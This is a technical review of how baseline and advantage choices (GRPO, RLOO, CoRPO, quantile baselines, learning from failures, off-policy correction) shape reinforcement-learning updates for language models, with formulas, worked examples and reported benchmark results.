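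$$r_i - \mu = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - b_i)$$

With eight answers, subtracting the mean reward of all eight gives each answer 7/8 of its RLOO advantage. The two advantages always have the same sign, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for the difference in size.

The baseline can also be the average over the whole batch, meaning all the answers to all the prompts in one update. An answer's own reward is then a tiny part of the baseline, so the expected update hardly changes, but the weights on individual answers do. Suppose the policy solves half the prompts in a batch 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The batch mean is about 0.5, so every correct answer gets a weight of about +0.5. If the baseline were each prompt's own success rate, a correct answer would get +0.1 on an easy prompt and +0.9 on a hard one. With reward-model scores, a batch mean can also flip the signs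 of the weights, as it did for the two prompts whose scores differed by a constant.

*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) found that these choices made little difference. A model with 0.5 billion parameters averaged 34.24 on eight mathematics benchmarks after GRPO and 34.22 after REINFORCE++, which normalizes across the batch. It averaged 34.75 after RLOO and 34.23 after Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the mean but skips the division. RLOO and Dr. GRPO have the same advantages up to a constant factor, so the half-point gap between them must come from something else, such as implementation details or chance. Gaps of that size between other methods are therefore weak evidence about the baseline.

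### Groups that teach nothing

If every answer in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is zero too, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that such a group has no effect on the policy, apart from any KL term, whether its answers are all perfect or all failures.

When rewards are 0 or 1 and the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, the chance of such a "silent" group is

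$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

In a group of eight answers, the chance that all are correct or all are wrong is 0.8% if the policy solves the prompt half the time, 43% if it solves it 10% or 90% of the time, and 66% if it solves it 5% of the time.

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with success rates based on 64 attempts at each by Llama-3.1-8B. The formula predicts that, on average, 44% of groups of eight answers and 17% of groups of 64 would give no training signal. The model had solved 11.2% of the problems either every time or never, and the formula predicts no signal from those at any group size. As the policy improves, more groups give no signal because it starts to solve easy prompts every time. Niu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *From Absolute to Relative* that the share of prompts with mixed results fell below 40% late in training.

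A method called DAPO discards groups whose answers all get the same reward and samples replacements. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, it learned faster than GRPO but needed 3.5 times as many samples.

Niu and colleagues instead broke the ties by training a model to rank the answers in a group and adjusting the rewards by rank, keeping correct answers above incorrect ones. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 36.3% to 38.0%. Ranking equally correct answers in random order still raised it to 37.5%, so most of the gain did not require telling better answers from worse ones.

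### The weight of a lone success

For right-or-wrong rewards, the advantages depend only on how many answers are correct. If $k$ of $G$ are correct, the mean is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which gives

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

With 16 answers:

| Correct answers | Each correct answer | Each wrong answer | Each correct answer, no division |
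|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | +0.94 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | +0.06 |

A lone correct answer gets a weight of $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.87, compared with 1 when half the answers are correct. Dropping the division shrinks all these weights. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a nearly threefold reduction for a group of eight, which applies when one answer differs from the other seven.

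The group as a whole behaves differently from its loudest member. Bay and Yearick prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's update from one group is exactly

$$\sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

where $\bar s_+$ is the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over the correct answers and $\bar s_-$ the average over the wrong ones. The factor $\sigma$ is 0.24 when one answer in 16 is correct and 0.5 when eight are. Despite the large weight on its one success, the lopsided group gets a multiplier about half as large as the even one. Without the division, the factor is $\sigma^2$, and the lopsided group gets less than a quarter of the even group's multiplier.

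The division therefore shifts effort toward very hard and very easy prompts, which changes what training maximizes. In large groups, GRPO without the division raises the average of each prompt's success rate $p$. With the division, it raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, whose slope is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A small gain in success rate is multiplied by 4.6 on a prompt the policy solves 5% of the time, and by 2 on one it solves half the time. Both objectives are highest when the policy solves everything, but they weight prompts differently, which matters when improving on one prompt means getting worse at another.

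In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the hardest quarter of 6,000 prompts reached an average success rate of 0.99 with division by the standard deviation and 0.88 without it. The simulation doesn't test the trade-off between prompts, because each prompt had its own parameter and training on one couldn't affect another. The division also at least doubles every advantage when rewards are 0 or 1, so larger steps may explain part of the difference.

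Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards can even change where training ends on a single prompt if an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group* studies a diversity bonus that makes the policy settle on a mixture of two answers. Dividing by the standard deviation moved the predicted mixture by up to 0.19. Trained 9-billion-parameter models ended within 0.01 of the prediction at the two group sizes tested.

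### Lucky guesses

A large weight on a rare success makes sense if the policy found the solution by reasoning, but less sense if it guessed. On a multiple-choice question with four options, guessing gets four answers in 16 right on average. A group of 16 with only one correct answer has done worse than that, but GRPO still gives the correct answer a weight of 3.87.

Wang and colleagues use the term "spurious advantage" for the part of the weight that comes from guessing. They write the success rate as $p_r + (1-p_r)\,p_g$, where $p_r$ is the chance that the policy reasons correctly and $p_g$ is the chance that it is right when it doesn't. A policy that reasons correctly 10% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options is right 32.5% of the time, and 69% of its correct answers are guesses.

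Their alternative, SignBalance, gives every correct answer a weight of +1. With $n^+$ correct answers and $n^-$ wrong ones, each wrong answer gets $-n^+/n^-$, so that the weights in the group still add up to zero. They trained the 0.5-billion-parameter model on about 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with 16 answers per problem, and tested it on four benchmarks with free-form answers and four with a small set of possible answers. Some of the scores were:

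| Benchmark | GRPO | DAPO | SignBalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT-Math (multiple choice) | 65.62 | 71.88 | 71.88 |
| AQuA (multiple choice) | 29.53 | 36.22 | 35.43 |
| MATH-500 (free-form) | 56.60 | 55.40 | 53.60 |
| Average of all eight | 34.24 | 36.27 | 36.61 |

With a 3-billion-parameter model and a partly different set of benchmarks, the average rose from 42.80 to 43.78. A 7-billion-parameter search agent averaged 37.80 on six question-answering benchmarks, compared with 36.00 for Search-R1, an earlier method.

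The gains on multiple-choice tests fit the theory, but the evidence for guessing is indirect. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the correct answers that training reinforced were guesses. About 56% of the training problems had answers from a limited set, but the largest such category was whole numbers from −10 to 10, where a random guess is right only 4.76% of the time. DAPO also came within 0.34 points of SignBalance on average, although it keeps GRPO's weights for every group it doesn't discard.

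Another possible explanation is that SignBalance shifts training weight from hard prompts to easy ones, whether or not the correct answers were guesses. It multiplies GRPO's advantages by $\sqrt{n^+/n^-}$, so the group mean is still the zero point and every sign stays the same. A group with one correct answer in 16 gets about a quarter of its former weight, while a group with 15 correct gets nearly four times as much, and its one wrong answer has an advantage of −15.

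### The bias in mixed groups

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that GRPO learns only from mixed groups, those with at least one correct and one wrong answer. Suppose the policy solves a prompt 10% of the time and samples eight answers. About 43% of groups contain no correct answer, so GRPO learns nothing from them. In the remaining 57%, the average success rate is 17.6%, because the groups with no successes are excluded. GRPO uses each group's average as the baseline, so in the groups it learns from, the baseline is on average higher than the policy's true success rate.

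They prove that, before any division by the standard deviation, this happens for every prompt with a success rate below one half and the opposite happens above one half. Within mixed groups, correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit, and wrong answers to easy prompts get too small a penalty. In the example, a correct answer should have an advantage of 0.90 but averages 0.79. On a prompt that the policy solves 90% of the time, a wrong answer should have an advantage of −0.90 but averages −0.79.

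Yang and colleagues state that the group mean equals the true success rate on average when the silent groups are included. The bias in their theorem appears only when those groups are excluded.

It also has less effect on the update than the paper's title suggests. The 0.79 is almost exactly 7/8 of 0.90. That is the same constant factor that separates the plain mean from RLOO, and a change in the learning rate can compensate for it. Wrong answers to the hard prompt get a distorted penalty in mixed groups, −0.17 on average instead of −0.10, but no penalty in silent groups. Over all groups, the average penalty is again 7/8 of the right size. Since silent groups contribute nothing, the average update from mixed groups points in the same direction as the average from all groups but is larger. For this prompt, it is 1.54 times the true gradient. A developer who keeps sampling until a group is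 mixed therefore gives the hard prompt extra weight, even though each correct answer to it seems to get too little credit.

Dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias. If the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, the true mean and standard deviation would give a correct answer a weight of 4.36. When they are estimated from a group of eight answers, the weight cannot exceed $\sqrt 7$, or about 2.65.

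Yang and colleagues give hard prompts more weight and easy ones less, based on a running estimate of what the model can solve. They report better results on five mathematics benchmarks. SignBalance shifts weight the other way, and it also raised average scores. Both results can be true because the studies used different models and benchmarks, but higher scores alone do not show that either team's explanation is right.

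### Extreme scores and noisy judges

Even when rewards are accurate, a failed answer can get a positive advantage because worse failures lower the group's average. This is one reason some developers use fixed thresholds. Inaccurate rewards cause more advantages to have the wrong sign.

Suppose a reward model scores four answers at 0, 0.8, 1 and 6, but the answer that scored 6 is wrong and should have scored 0. The mean should be 0.45 but is 1.95, so the adequate answer (0.8) and the excellent one (1) both get negative advantages. In general, an error of $e$ in one score moves the mean of a group of $G$ answers by $e/G$. This reverses the sign of the advantage for every other answer whose reward lies between the old mean and the new one. The same error in a group of 16 would move the mean by only 0.375.

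Niu and colleagues attribute extreme scores to how developers train reward models. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers widens, so the scores have no fixed range unless something else limits them.

In *MC-GRPO*, Kim (2026) measured sign errors by comparing small groups with a reference group of 128 answers to the same prompt. The errors were most common in groups of two and four. To test whether these errors do harm, Kim flipped the signs of randomly chosen advantages during training. Accuracy fell steadily as more signs were flipped, and was about 4% lower when 5% of the signs were wrong. But random flips may do more damage than a shifted mean, because they can affect any answer, while a small shift changes the sign only for answers close to the mean, whose advantages were already small.

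To fix this, Kim samples an extra answer and uses the median score, which barely changes when one score is extreme. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, this raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 78.92% to 83.54% with two answers per update and from 81.34% to 84.01% with four. With eight, the gain was only 0.07 points. In the two-answer case, sampling the extra answer but keeping the mean reached 79.68%, so the extra answer accounts for little of the improvement.

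A median offers less protection when every score is somewhat noisy, as happens when another language model acts as the judge. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had such judges score travel plans for groups of people. One judge always gave identical inputs the same score, but changing only the order in which a plan discussed the travelers moved its score from 3.5 to 5.5 on a ten-point scale.

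They also calculated how often such noise leaves the sign of an advantage correct. If the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma_\xi$, an answer whose true reward differs from the group's true mean by $\Delta$ gets the correct sign with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{|\Delta|}{\sigma_\xi\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the true rewards in a group of eight vary as much as the judge's errors do. An answer one standard deviation from the mean then gets the correct sign 86% of the time. For an answer a quarter of a standard deviation away, the figure is only 61%. Zheng and colleagues regard their estimate as a best case, since real judges also have systematic biases, such as a preference for longer answers.

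A larger group makes the mean more reliable but doesn't reduce the error in an answer's own score. When the answers are equally good, a noisy judge still gives them slightly different scores, and dividing by the standard deviation scales those differences up until they look as large as real differences in quality.

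## Fixed thresholds, quantiles and comparison answers as the baseline

A wrong answer can score above its group's average if rewards are graded, but not if they are only 0 or 1. Suppose a grader gives failed answers negative scores, and four answers to a hard prompt get −2, −2, −2 and −1. Their mean is −1.75, so the last answer has an advantage of +0.75 and training makes it more likely, even though it failed.

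### A floor under the average

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, put a floor under the group average:

$$b = \max(\tau, \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's mean reward and $\tau$ is the lowest reward that counts as acceptable. With $\tau = 0$, the four answers above get advantages of −2, −2, −2 and −1, so training lowers the probability of a failed answer each time it is sampled. Once $\mu$ exceeds $\tau$, the rule is GRPO's without the division by the standard deviation. A group with rewards of 0.5, 1, 1 and 1 has a baseline of 0.875, so training favors the better answers over the merely acceptable one.

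In the experiments, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, as a verifier. The model read a question and two candidate answers, one right and one wrong, and rated each answer −2, −1, 1 or 2. Its reward was 1 if it rated the right answer at least 3 points higher and 0.5 if the lead was smaller. The reward was −1 for a tie or a small lead for the wrong answer, and −2 for a large one. A judgment failed if its reward was below the threshold of 0. In one early batch of GRPO training, 18% of the sampled judgments failed but still had positive advantages.

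Garg and colleagues trained one pair of models on coding questions and another on mathematics, then tested each on both subjects with 16 attempts per item:

| Trained on | Tested on | Average accuracy, GRPO | Average accuracy, CoRPO | Right at least once, GRPO | Right at least once, CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1 | 65.5 | 87.8 | 87.2 |
| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2 | 61.7 | 88.8 | 90.1 |
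| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0 | 61.5 | 89.3 | 88.4 |
| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0 | 47.2 | 83.4 | 83.9 |

GRPO did better on the subject used for training, and CoRPO did better on the other subject. Garg and colleagues conclude that the floor improves generalization, but the gaps are small. The mathematics test has 157 items and the coding test has 196, so CoRPO's leads in the last column are about two items and one item.

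The CoRPO paper also argues that the floor corrects for unlucky sampling. The average of a small group falls below the policy's true average about half the time, and every answer in such a group then looks better than it is. These errors cancel out in the average update, but they can still reinforce whatever answers the policy happened to draw. With four answers per prompt, CoRPO was ahead outside the training subject after 100 steps.

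### Should a failed answer ever gain?

CoRPO rests on the premise that training should never reinforce a failed answer. The case for this depends on whether a failed answer with a higher score is closer to success. On a hard task, partial progress may be the only signal available. If no program passes all ten tests, the one that passes nine is probably the best place to continue from. But that program might, for example, hard-code the expected outputs, and reinforcing it would then make a real solution harder to find.

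A threshold doesn't necessarily discard partial credit. Suppose 90% of a policy's answers to a prompt score −2 and 10% score −1, with groups of four and a threshold of 0. Every group's average is below the threshold, so the baseline is constant and, by Williams's theorem, doesn't affect the average update. In a softmax policy with one logit for each kind of answer, the logit for −1 answers still rises by $0.36\alpha$ per group on average. Drawing a −1 answer lowers that logit, but drawing a −2 answer raises it and happens nine times as often.

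All of that rise comes from the 66% of groups in which every answer scored −2. Garg and colleagues, like many developers, discarded groups with identical rewards. In this example, discarding them changes the average from $+0.36\alpha$ to $-0.16\alpha$, so training shifts the policy toward the worse failure because it is the more common one. Under the plain group average, the figure is $+0.27\alpha$ whether or not training discards these groups, since they contribute nothing. A threshold combined with a filter can therefore reverse the effect of partial credit, though neither does so alone in this example.

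The results on hard coding items are consistent with this effect, though the experiments don't isolate it. Halfway through training, the GRPO model judged 87.0% of these items correctly at least once in 16 attempts, and the CoRPO model 75.6%. By the end, GRPO had fallen to 81.7% and CoRPO had risen to 80.9%. On hard mathematics items, which neither model had trained on, the two were level at the halfway point, and CoRPO finished ahead, 81.2% to 78.8%. Reinforcing the better failures seems to have helped early in training but not later. The task is an unusual test of partial progress, because moving from −2 to −1 often means only that the model is less confident in a wrong judgment.

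When a checker returns only 0 or 1, failed answers get no credit, but they can still differ in useful ways. *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that models improve more on problems where their wrong answers vary than on problems where they keep making the same mistake. Its method sorts the wrong answers in a group into classes. If there is only one class, it increases the penalty on all of them equally. If there are several, it divides the penalty unevenly according to how surprising each error is. *Don't Waste Mistakes* addresses groups where every answer fails, which GRPO ignores. It derives a training signal for them from the objective that developers use to fit reward models.

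### A quantile as a gate

*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang et al., 2025) replaces the mean with a quantile. Its baseline is the smallest reward in the group such that at least a fraction $K$ of the rewards are no higher, with $K$ normally set to 0.4. In the opening example that reward is −2, so the three worst answers get an advantage of 0. The best failed answer gets a positive advantage, whereas CoRPO would make that answer less likely.

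Wu and colleagues designed the method for rewards of 0 and 1, where it reduces to a switch. If $p$ is the share of correct answers in the group,

$$b_K = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p \le 1-K \\ 1 & \text{if } p > 1-K \end{cases}$$

With $K = 0.4$, the switch happens when 60% of the answers are correct. Below that point, correct answers have positive advantages and wrong ones have none. Above it, wrong answers have negative advantages and correct ones have none. The method keeps GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so with 16 answers the weights are:

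| Correct answers | GRPO, correct | GRPO, wrong | Quantile, correct | Quantile, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | +4.13 | 0 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +2.00 | 0 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0 | −2.31 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | 0 | −4.13 |

In every row, both methods give the same difference in weight between a correct and a wrong answer. The quantile moves the zero point so that the more common kind of answer usually has no weight. In training, about 80% of answers had an advantage of zero. When rewards are 0 or 1, Kim's median baseline works the same way, with $K = 0.5$.

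The quantile baseline was meant to control entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The policy stops sampling alternatives if entropy falls too far, and its choices become noisy if entropy rises too far. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO, using a looser upper limit on the clipped probability ratio to keep entropy from collapsing. Entropy instead surged early in training, mostly in answers with negative advantages, and accuracy later stalled. With the quantile baseline, entropy stayed steady and accuracy kept improving.

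Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 39.69% to 48.23%. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts barely rose, from 71.23% to 71.63%, so the gain came mostly from greater reliability on problems the model could already sometimes solve. Accuracy rose less on AIME 2025, from 32.71% to 34.90%. A 30-billion-parameter model also gained less on AIME 2024, going from 43.75% to 47.50%, and its accuracy on AMC 2023, an easier competition, fell from 90.00% to 89.38%. With $K$ set to 0.8, entropy rose, answers grew longer and accuracy leveled off early, while with $K$ at 0.2, entropy stayed low and accuracy improved little.

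Wu and colleagues also offer a proof that, among all baselines from 0 to 1, theirs increases entropy least on hard prompts and most on easy ones. The proof includes only the change to the sampled answer's score. REINFORCE also changes the other answers' scores, and once those changes are included, a baseline fixed in advance has no effect on the average update and so, at least for small steps, no effect on the average change in entropy.

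Clipping is a more likely explanation for what they measured. It stops a positive advantage from raising a token's probability beyond one limit and a negative advantage from lowering it beyond another, so its effect depends on whether positive or negative advantages have more weight. They also tested each half of the switch separately. With the looser clipping limit, ignoring wrong answers on hard prompts produced nearly the whole benefit. With the standard limit, ignoring correct answers on easy prompts mattered more.

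### Learning only from successes or only from failures

When rewards are 0 and 1, a policy learns only from its successes if the baseline is 0 and only from its failures if the baseline is 1. The average on-policy update is the same for both baselines, by Williams's theorem. For example, suppose a policy gives a common correct answer a probability of 0.3, a rare correct answer 0.1 and a wrong answer 0.6. Under either baseline, the common answer's score rises by $0.18\alpha$ per draw on average and the rare one's by $0.06\alpha$.

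The two cases spread this rise very differently over individual draws. When the policy learns only from successes, the rare correct answer gains $0.9\alpha$ on the one draw in ten that produces it and loses $0.1\alpha$ whenever the policy draws the common correct answer. When the policy learns only from failures, the rare answer gains $0.1\alpha$ on the six draws in ten that produce the wrong answer. With few samples, a policy that learns only from successes can easily lose a good answer it seldom tries. Chung and colleagues observed this committal behavior in bandits.

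*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two extremes on 7,500 mathematics problems. It measured Pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and a high Pass@256 shows that the model can still find a wide range of solutions.

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned only from successes, its Pass@1 rose, but with more than eight attempts per problem it solved fewer problems than the original model. Learning only from failures gave a similar Pass@1 to PPO and GRPO and did better than both at 256 attempts. It also kept entropy close to the original model's, while learning only from successes made entropy fall quickly.

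The researchers turned off the mode in which Qwen3-4B reasons at length before answering, then tested whether training could recover the lost ability. On the MATH test set, the model trained only on failures scored 94.0% with one attempt per problem and 98.0% with 64. The model trained with GRPO scored 93.9% and 98.2%, and the original model with its reasoning mode on scored 94.5% and 97.8%. Training only on successes did not improve the model.

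An update that makes a wrong answer less likely raises the probabilities of the other answers in proportion to their current values. Zhu and colleagues conclude that learning from failures works by refining the probabilities the model already assigns, so it should work best when the model's next most likely answers are correct. If they are wrong, the update makes other wrong answers more likely.

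Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested this approach on three models and got worse results. Learning only from failures matched DAPO at 32 attempts on Qwen2.5-7B-Math, but not on the other two. With failures alone, Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text, as probability kept moving from likely tokens to irrelevant ones. With successes alone, it began guessing answers without working through the problems. The third model, already trained to imitate long reasoning, got worse under either method and improved only when it learned from both successes and failures.

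They also varied the relative weights of successes and failures. On Qwen2.5-7B-Math, validation results were best when failures counted twice as much as usual relative to successes. Any such pair of weights is equivalent to a baseline and a step size. On a prompt that the policy solves half the time, doubling the weight of failures is the same as raising the baseline from 0.5 to 0.67 and making the steps 1.5 times as large. Tang and colleagues found that the ratio of the two weights affected training much more than their absolute size did.

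### What failures contribute during normal training

Training on failures alone may not reveal what failures do when successes are present. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) separated the effects of failures and successes within ordinary training runs. They collected answers from the fully trained model, then calculated at earlier checkpoints whether each part of the update would have made those answers more or less likely. They did this for PPO on two small models trained on preferences and for GRPO on a model learning to call software tools.

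In all three cases, positive advantages pushed the model toward the final answers and negative advantages pushed it away, so the two parts of the update nearly canceled. But when a model trained only on examples to avoid, the negative updates consistently pushed toward its final answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that failures keep the policy exploring during normal training. However, they did not measure the diversity of its answers, and an update that points away from the final answers need not point toward better ones. In the three-answer example above, successes and failures push the same way on average, so the opposition Wang and colleagues found must come from something the example leaves out, such as graded rewards, clipping or similarities between answers.

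Adjusting the weight of negative updates during training improved average scores on all the tasks tested. The schedules weakened these updates for some tasks and strengthened them for others, so the results don't support a single balance for every task.

Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, compared many weighting rules on 25,000 programming problems. In one, they kept the weight of successes from GRPO's mean baseline and doubled the weight of failures. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, and on AIME 2024, which tests mathematics that this reinforcement learning did not cover:

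| Method | LiveCodeBench, Pass@1 | LiveCodeBench, Pass@100 | AIME 2024, Pass@1 | AIME 2024, Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.4 | 62.5 | 37.9 | 81.4 |
| Failures doubled | 35.7 | 60.5 | 43.1 | 79.2 |
| FADE | 40.7 | 68.2 | 44.5 | 83.7 |

Doubling the weight of failures lowered Pass@100 on both tests, whereas Zhu and colleagues' results would suggest an increase. It raised accuracy on AIME, but the standard deviations there are about 5 points, so that gain is uncertain.

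Entropy remained high in the runs that emphasized failures, but across methods it did not correlate with Pass@100. A policy can have high next-token entropy without being able to find more solutions. Zhu and colleagues measured Pass@k directly, so their finding doesn't depend on entropy, but the lack of correlation weakens their explanation for the finding.

Decugis and colleagues found a different kind of narrowing in the model's parameters. They measured how much of the output layer's total change during training lay along a single direction. The share was 78–96% when training emphasized failures and about 61–62% when it balanced successes and failures. They argue that correct programs resemble one another while wrong ones differ, so adding up the corrections for many wrong programs cancels most of them and leaves only what the failures share. The model therefore learns quickly at first,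 but mostly in one direction.

FADE, the paper's own method, starts with balanced weights and an emphasis on hard problems, then gives failures more weight once entropy drops below a target. Most of its improvement probably comes from the emphasis on hard problems, because a balanced rule with a fixed emphasis on them reached 40.3% and 66.0% on LiveCodeBench, close to FADE's 40.7% and 68.2%.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the models had opposite problems. Zhu and colleagues' models were losing variety, and learning from failures preserved it. Ignoring failures on hard prompts helped Wu and colleagues' model, which already had too much entropy. A higher baseline can therefore help a model that is losing variety but harm one whose entropy is already too high.

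### Another answer as the bar

A developer can also use a comparison answer as the baseline. The grader scores a new answer $y$ and the comparison answer $y'$ to the same prompt, and the reward is the difference, $r(x,y) - r(x,y')$. The comparison answer might be a stored answer from a person or an earlier model, or one that the policy has just generated.

Subtracting the comparison answer's score cancels the arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores, as any baseline set separately for each prompt does. If training then subtracts the group average, a stored comparison answer has no effect, because the same score was subtracted from every answer in the group. The comparison answer does matter when a judge reports only which of the two answers is better, because it then determines whether each answer gets a reward of 0 or 1. If the policy almost always loses to the comparison answer, or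 almost always beats it, most groups will be all losses or all wins and give no signal.

When each answer is compared with a fresh answer from the current policy, the bar rises as the policy improves. If the reward is the difference in scores, this is RLOO with two answers, and the comparison answer's score is a noisy estimate of the policy's average. If the reward is the probability of winning, the value baseline is exactly ½ and needs no critic, because two independent draws from the same policy are equally likely to be preferred. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the wrong answer in the running example wins 40% of the time against the policy's own answers, the adequate one 59% and the excellent one 64%.

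Changing the comparison answer changes these percentages but not their order, because the Bradley–Terry model gives every answer a single score. Real preferences may not fit on one scale. Suppose people prefer a concise answer to a detailed one, the detailed one to a friendly one, and the friendly one to the concise one. Training against a stored concise answer then favors the friendly answer, while training against a stored friendly answer favors the detailed one. The comparison answer therefore determines which model training produces, and subtracting an average afterward cannot change that.

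## Baselines when the training answers come from an older or different model

Williams's theorem assumes that the current policy wrote the training answers, but in large training runs an older copy often wrote them. In the typical setup used in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025), some GPUs generate answers while others update the policy, and the generating GPUs receive the new parameters only at intervals. Keeping the two groups in step would leave hardware idle, especially when a reward takes minutes or hours because a program has to run or a person has to read the answer. A strictly on-policy method also has to discard every answer after one update. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, add that developers may want to replay old answers or mix in expert demonstrations.

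### Where the proof breaks

The on-policy proof shows that the average of $b\,\nabla\log\pi$ over the policy's own answers is zero. If a behavior policy $q$ writes the answers, the same average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\big] = b\sum_y q(y|x)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)}$$

On-policy, $q$ equals $\pi$ and cancels the denominator. Off-policy, this cancellation fails, so a constant baseline changes the average update even though it is independent of the sampled answer, as *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) requires.

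For the softmax policy of the running example, the average push on answer $k$'s score becomes

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta_k]}{\alpha} = q_k\,(r_k - b) - \pi_k\,(\bar r_q - b)$$

where $\bar r_q$ is the behavior policy's average reward. The baseline contributes $b(\pi_k - q_k)$, which is zero only if the two policies give the answer the same probability. A positive baseline pushes each answer further in the direction it has already moved.

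Suppose the policy has moved from (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), but training still uses answers from the starting policy:

| Training answers | Baseline | Wrong | Adequate | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Any | −0.140 | +0.050 | +0.090 |
| Old | 0 | −0.084 | +0.110 | −0.026 |
| Old | 0.42 | −0.210 | +0.152 | +0.058 |
| Old | 0.9 | −0.354 | +0.200 | +0.154 |

Training on fresh answers raises the excellent answer's score the most. With old answers and a baseline of 0, its score falls, because the policy now gives it a probability of 0.3 but it makes up only 0.1 of the old data.

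*Stable Asynchrony* (2026) shows that multiplying each update by the importance weight $\pi(y|x)/q(y|x)$ makes a constant baseline drop out of the average again, provided that the behavior policy $q$ gives nonzero probability to every answer the policy could produce. But the weight for a whole answer is a product over its tokens. If the policy makes each of 1,000 tokens just 1% more likely than the behavior policy did, the weight is about 21,000. Developers therefore cap the weights or apply them token by token, which brings back some bias. Training can fail even with capped weights. In one *Stable Asynchrony* run that used them, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned an arithmetic game from answers ten steps out of date, and its accuracy fell almost to zero within about 50 steps.

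### Where training on old answers ends

Arnal and colleagues studied what happens with no correction at all. Their method, Asymmetric REINFORCE or AsymRE, maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[(r(y) - b)\,\log\pi(y)\big]$$

This is not the policy's average reward, so even a perfect optimizer may miss the best policy. For a softmax policy with a separate score for each answer, trained with exact average updates, Arnal and colleagues worked out where training ends. If $b$ is below $\bar r_q$, the final policy is

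$$\pi_\infty(y) = \frac{\max\big(0,\; q(y)\,(r(y)-b) - c\big)}{\bar r_q - b}$$

where $c$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy's own starting point makes no difference.

The push formula explains this result. At each step, an answer's score rises by $q_k(r_k - b)$ minus $\pi_k(\bar r_q - b)$, a term that grows as the answer becomes more probable. Eventually the scores of all the surviving answers rise at the same rate, $c$. If an answer's $q_k(r_k - b)$ is less than $c$, its score rises more slowly than theirs and its probability shrinks exponentially.

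In the running example, the starting policy writes the answers and $\bar r_q$ is 0.42. The last column of this table repeats the process for 20 rounds, with each round's final policy writing the answers for the next:

| Baseline | Wrong | Adequate | Excellent | Excellent after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.97 |
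| 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a baseline of 0.4, the downward push on the adequate answer's score never exceeds 0.02, so the score rises by at least 0.14 per step. The excellent answer's score rises by at most 0.06. Although the excellent answer has the highest reward, its probability falls to zero because the old policy sampled it so rarely. Later rounds cannot raise it again, since a policy never samples an answer with zero probability. In a finite run the probability would be tiny rather than zero, but the practical effect is much the same.

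Arnal and colleagues proved that repeated rounds reach the best answer only if the baseline is below a cutoff, which is about 0.29 in this example. They also proved that no round lowers the average reward if the baseline is below the behavior policy's average, so a developer watching the reward would get no warning that training will miss the best answer. With a baseline of 0.4, the average reward jumps from 0.42 to 0.80 in the first round and then stays there. A very low baseline avoids this problem but makes learning slow, as the row for −1 shows.

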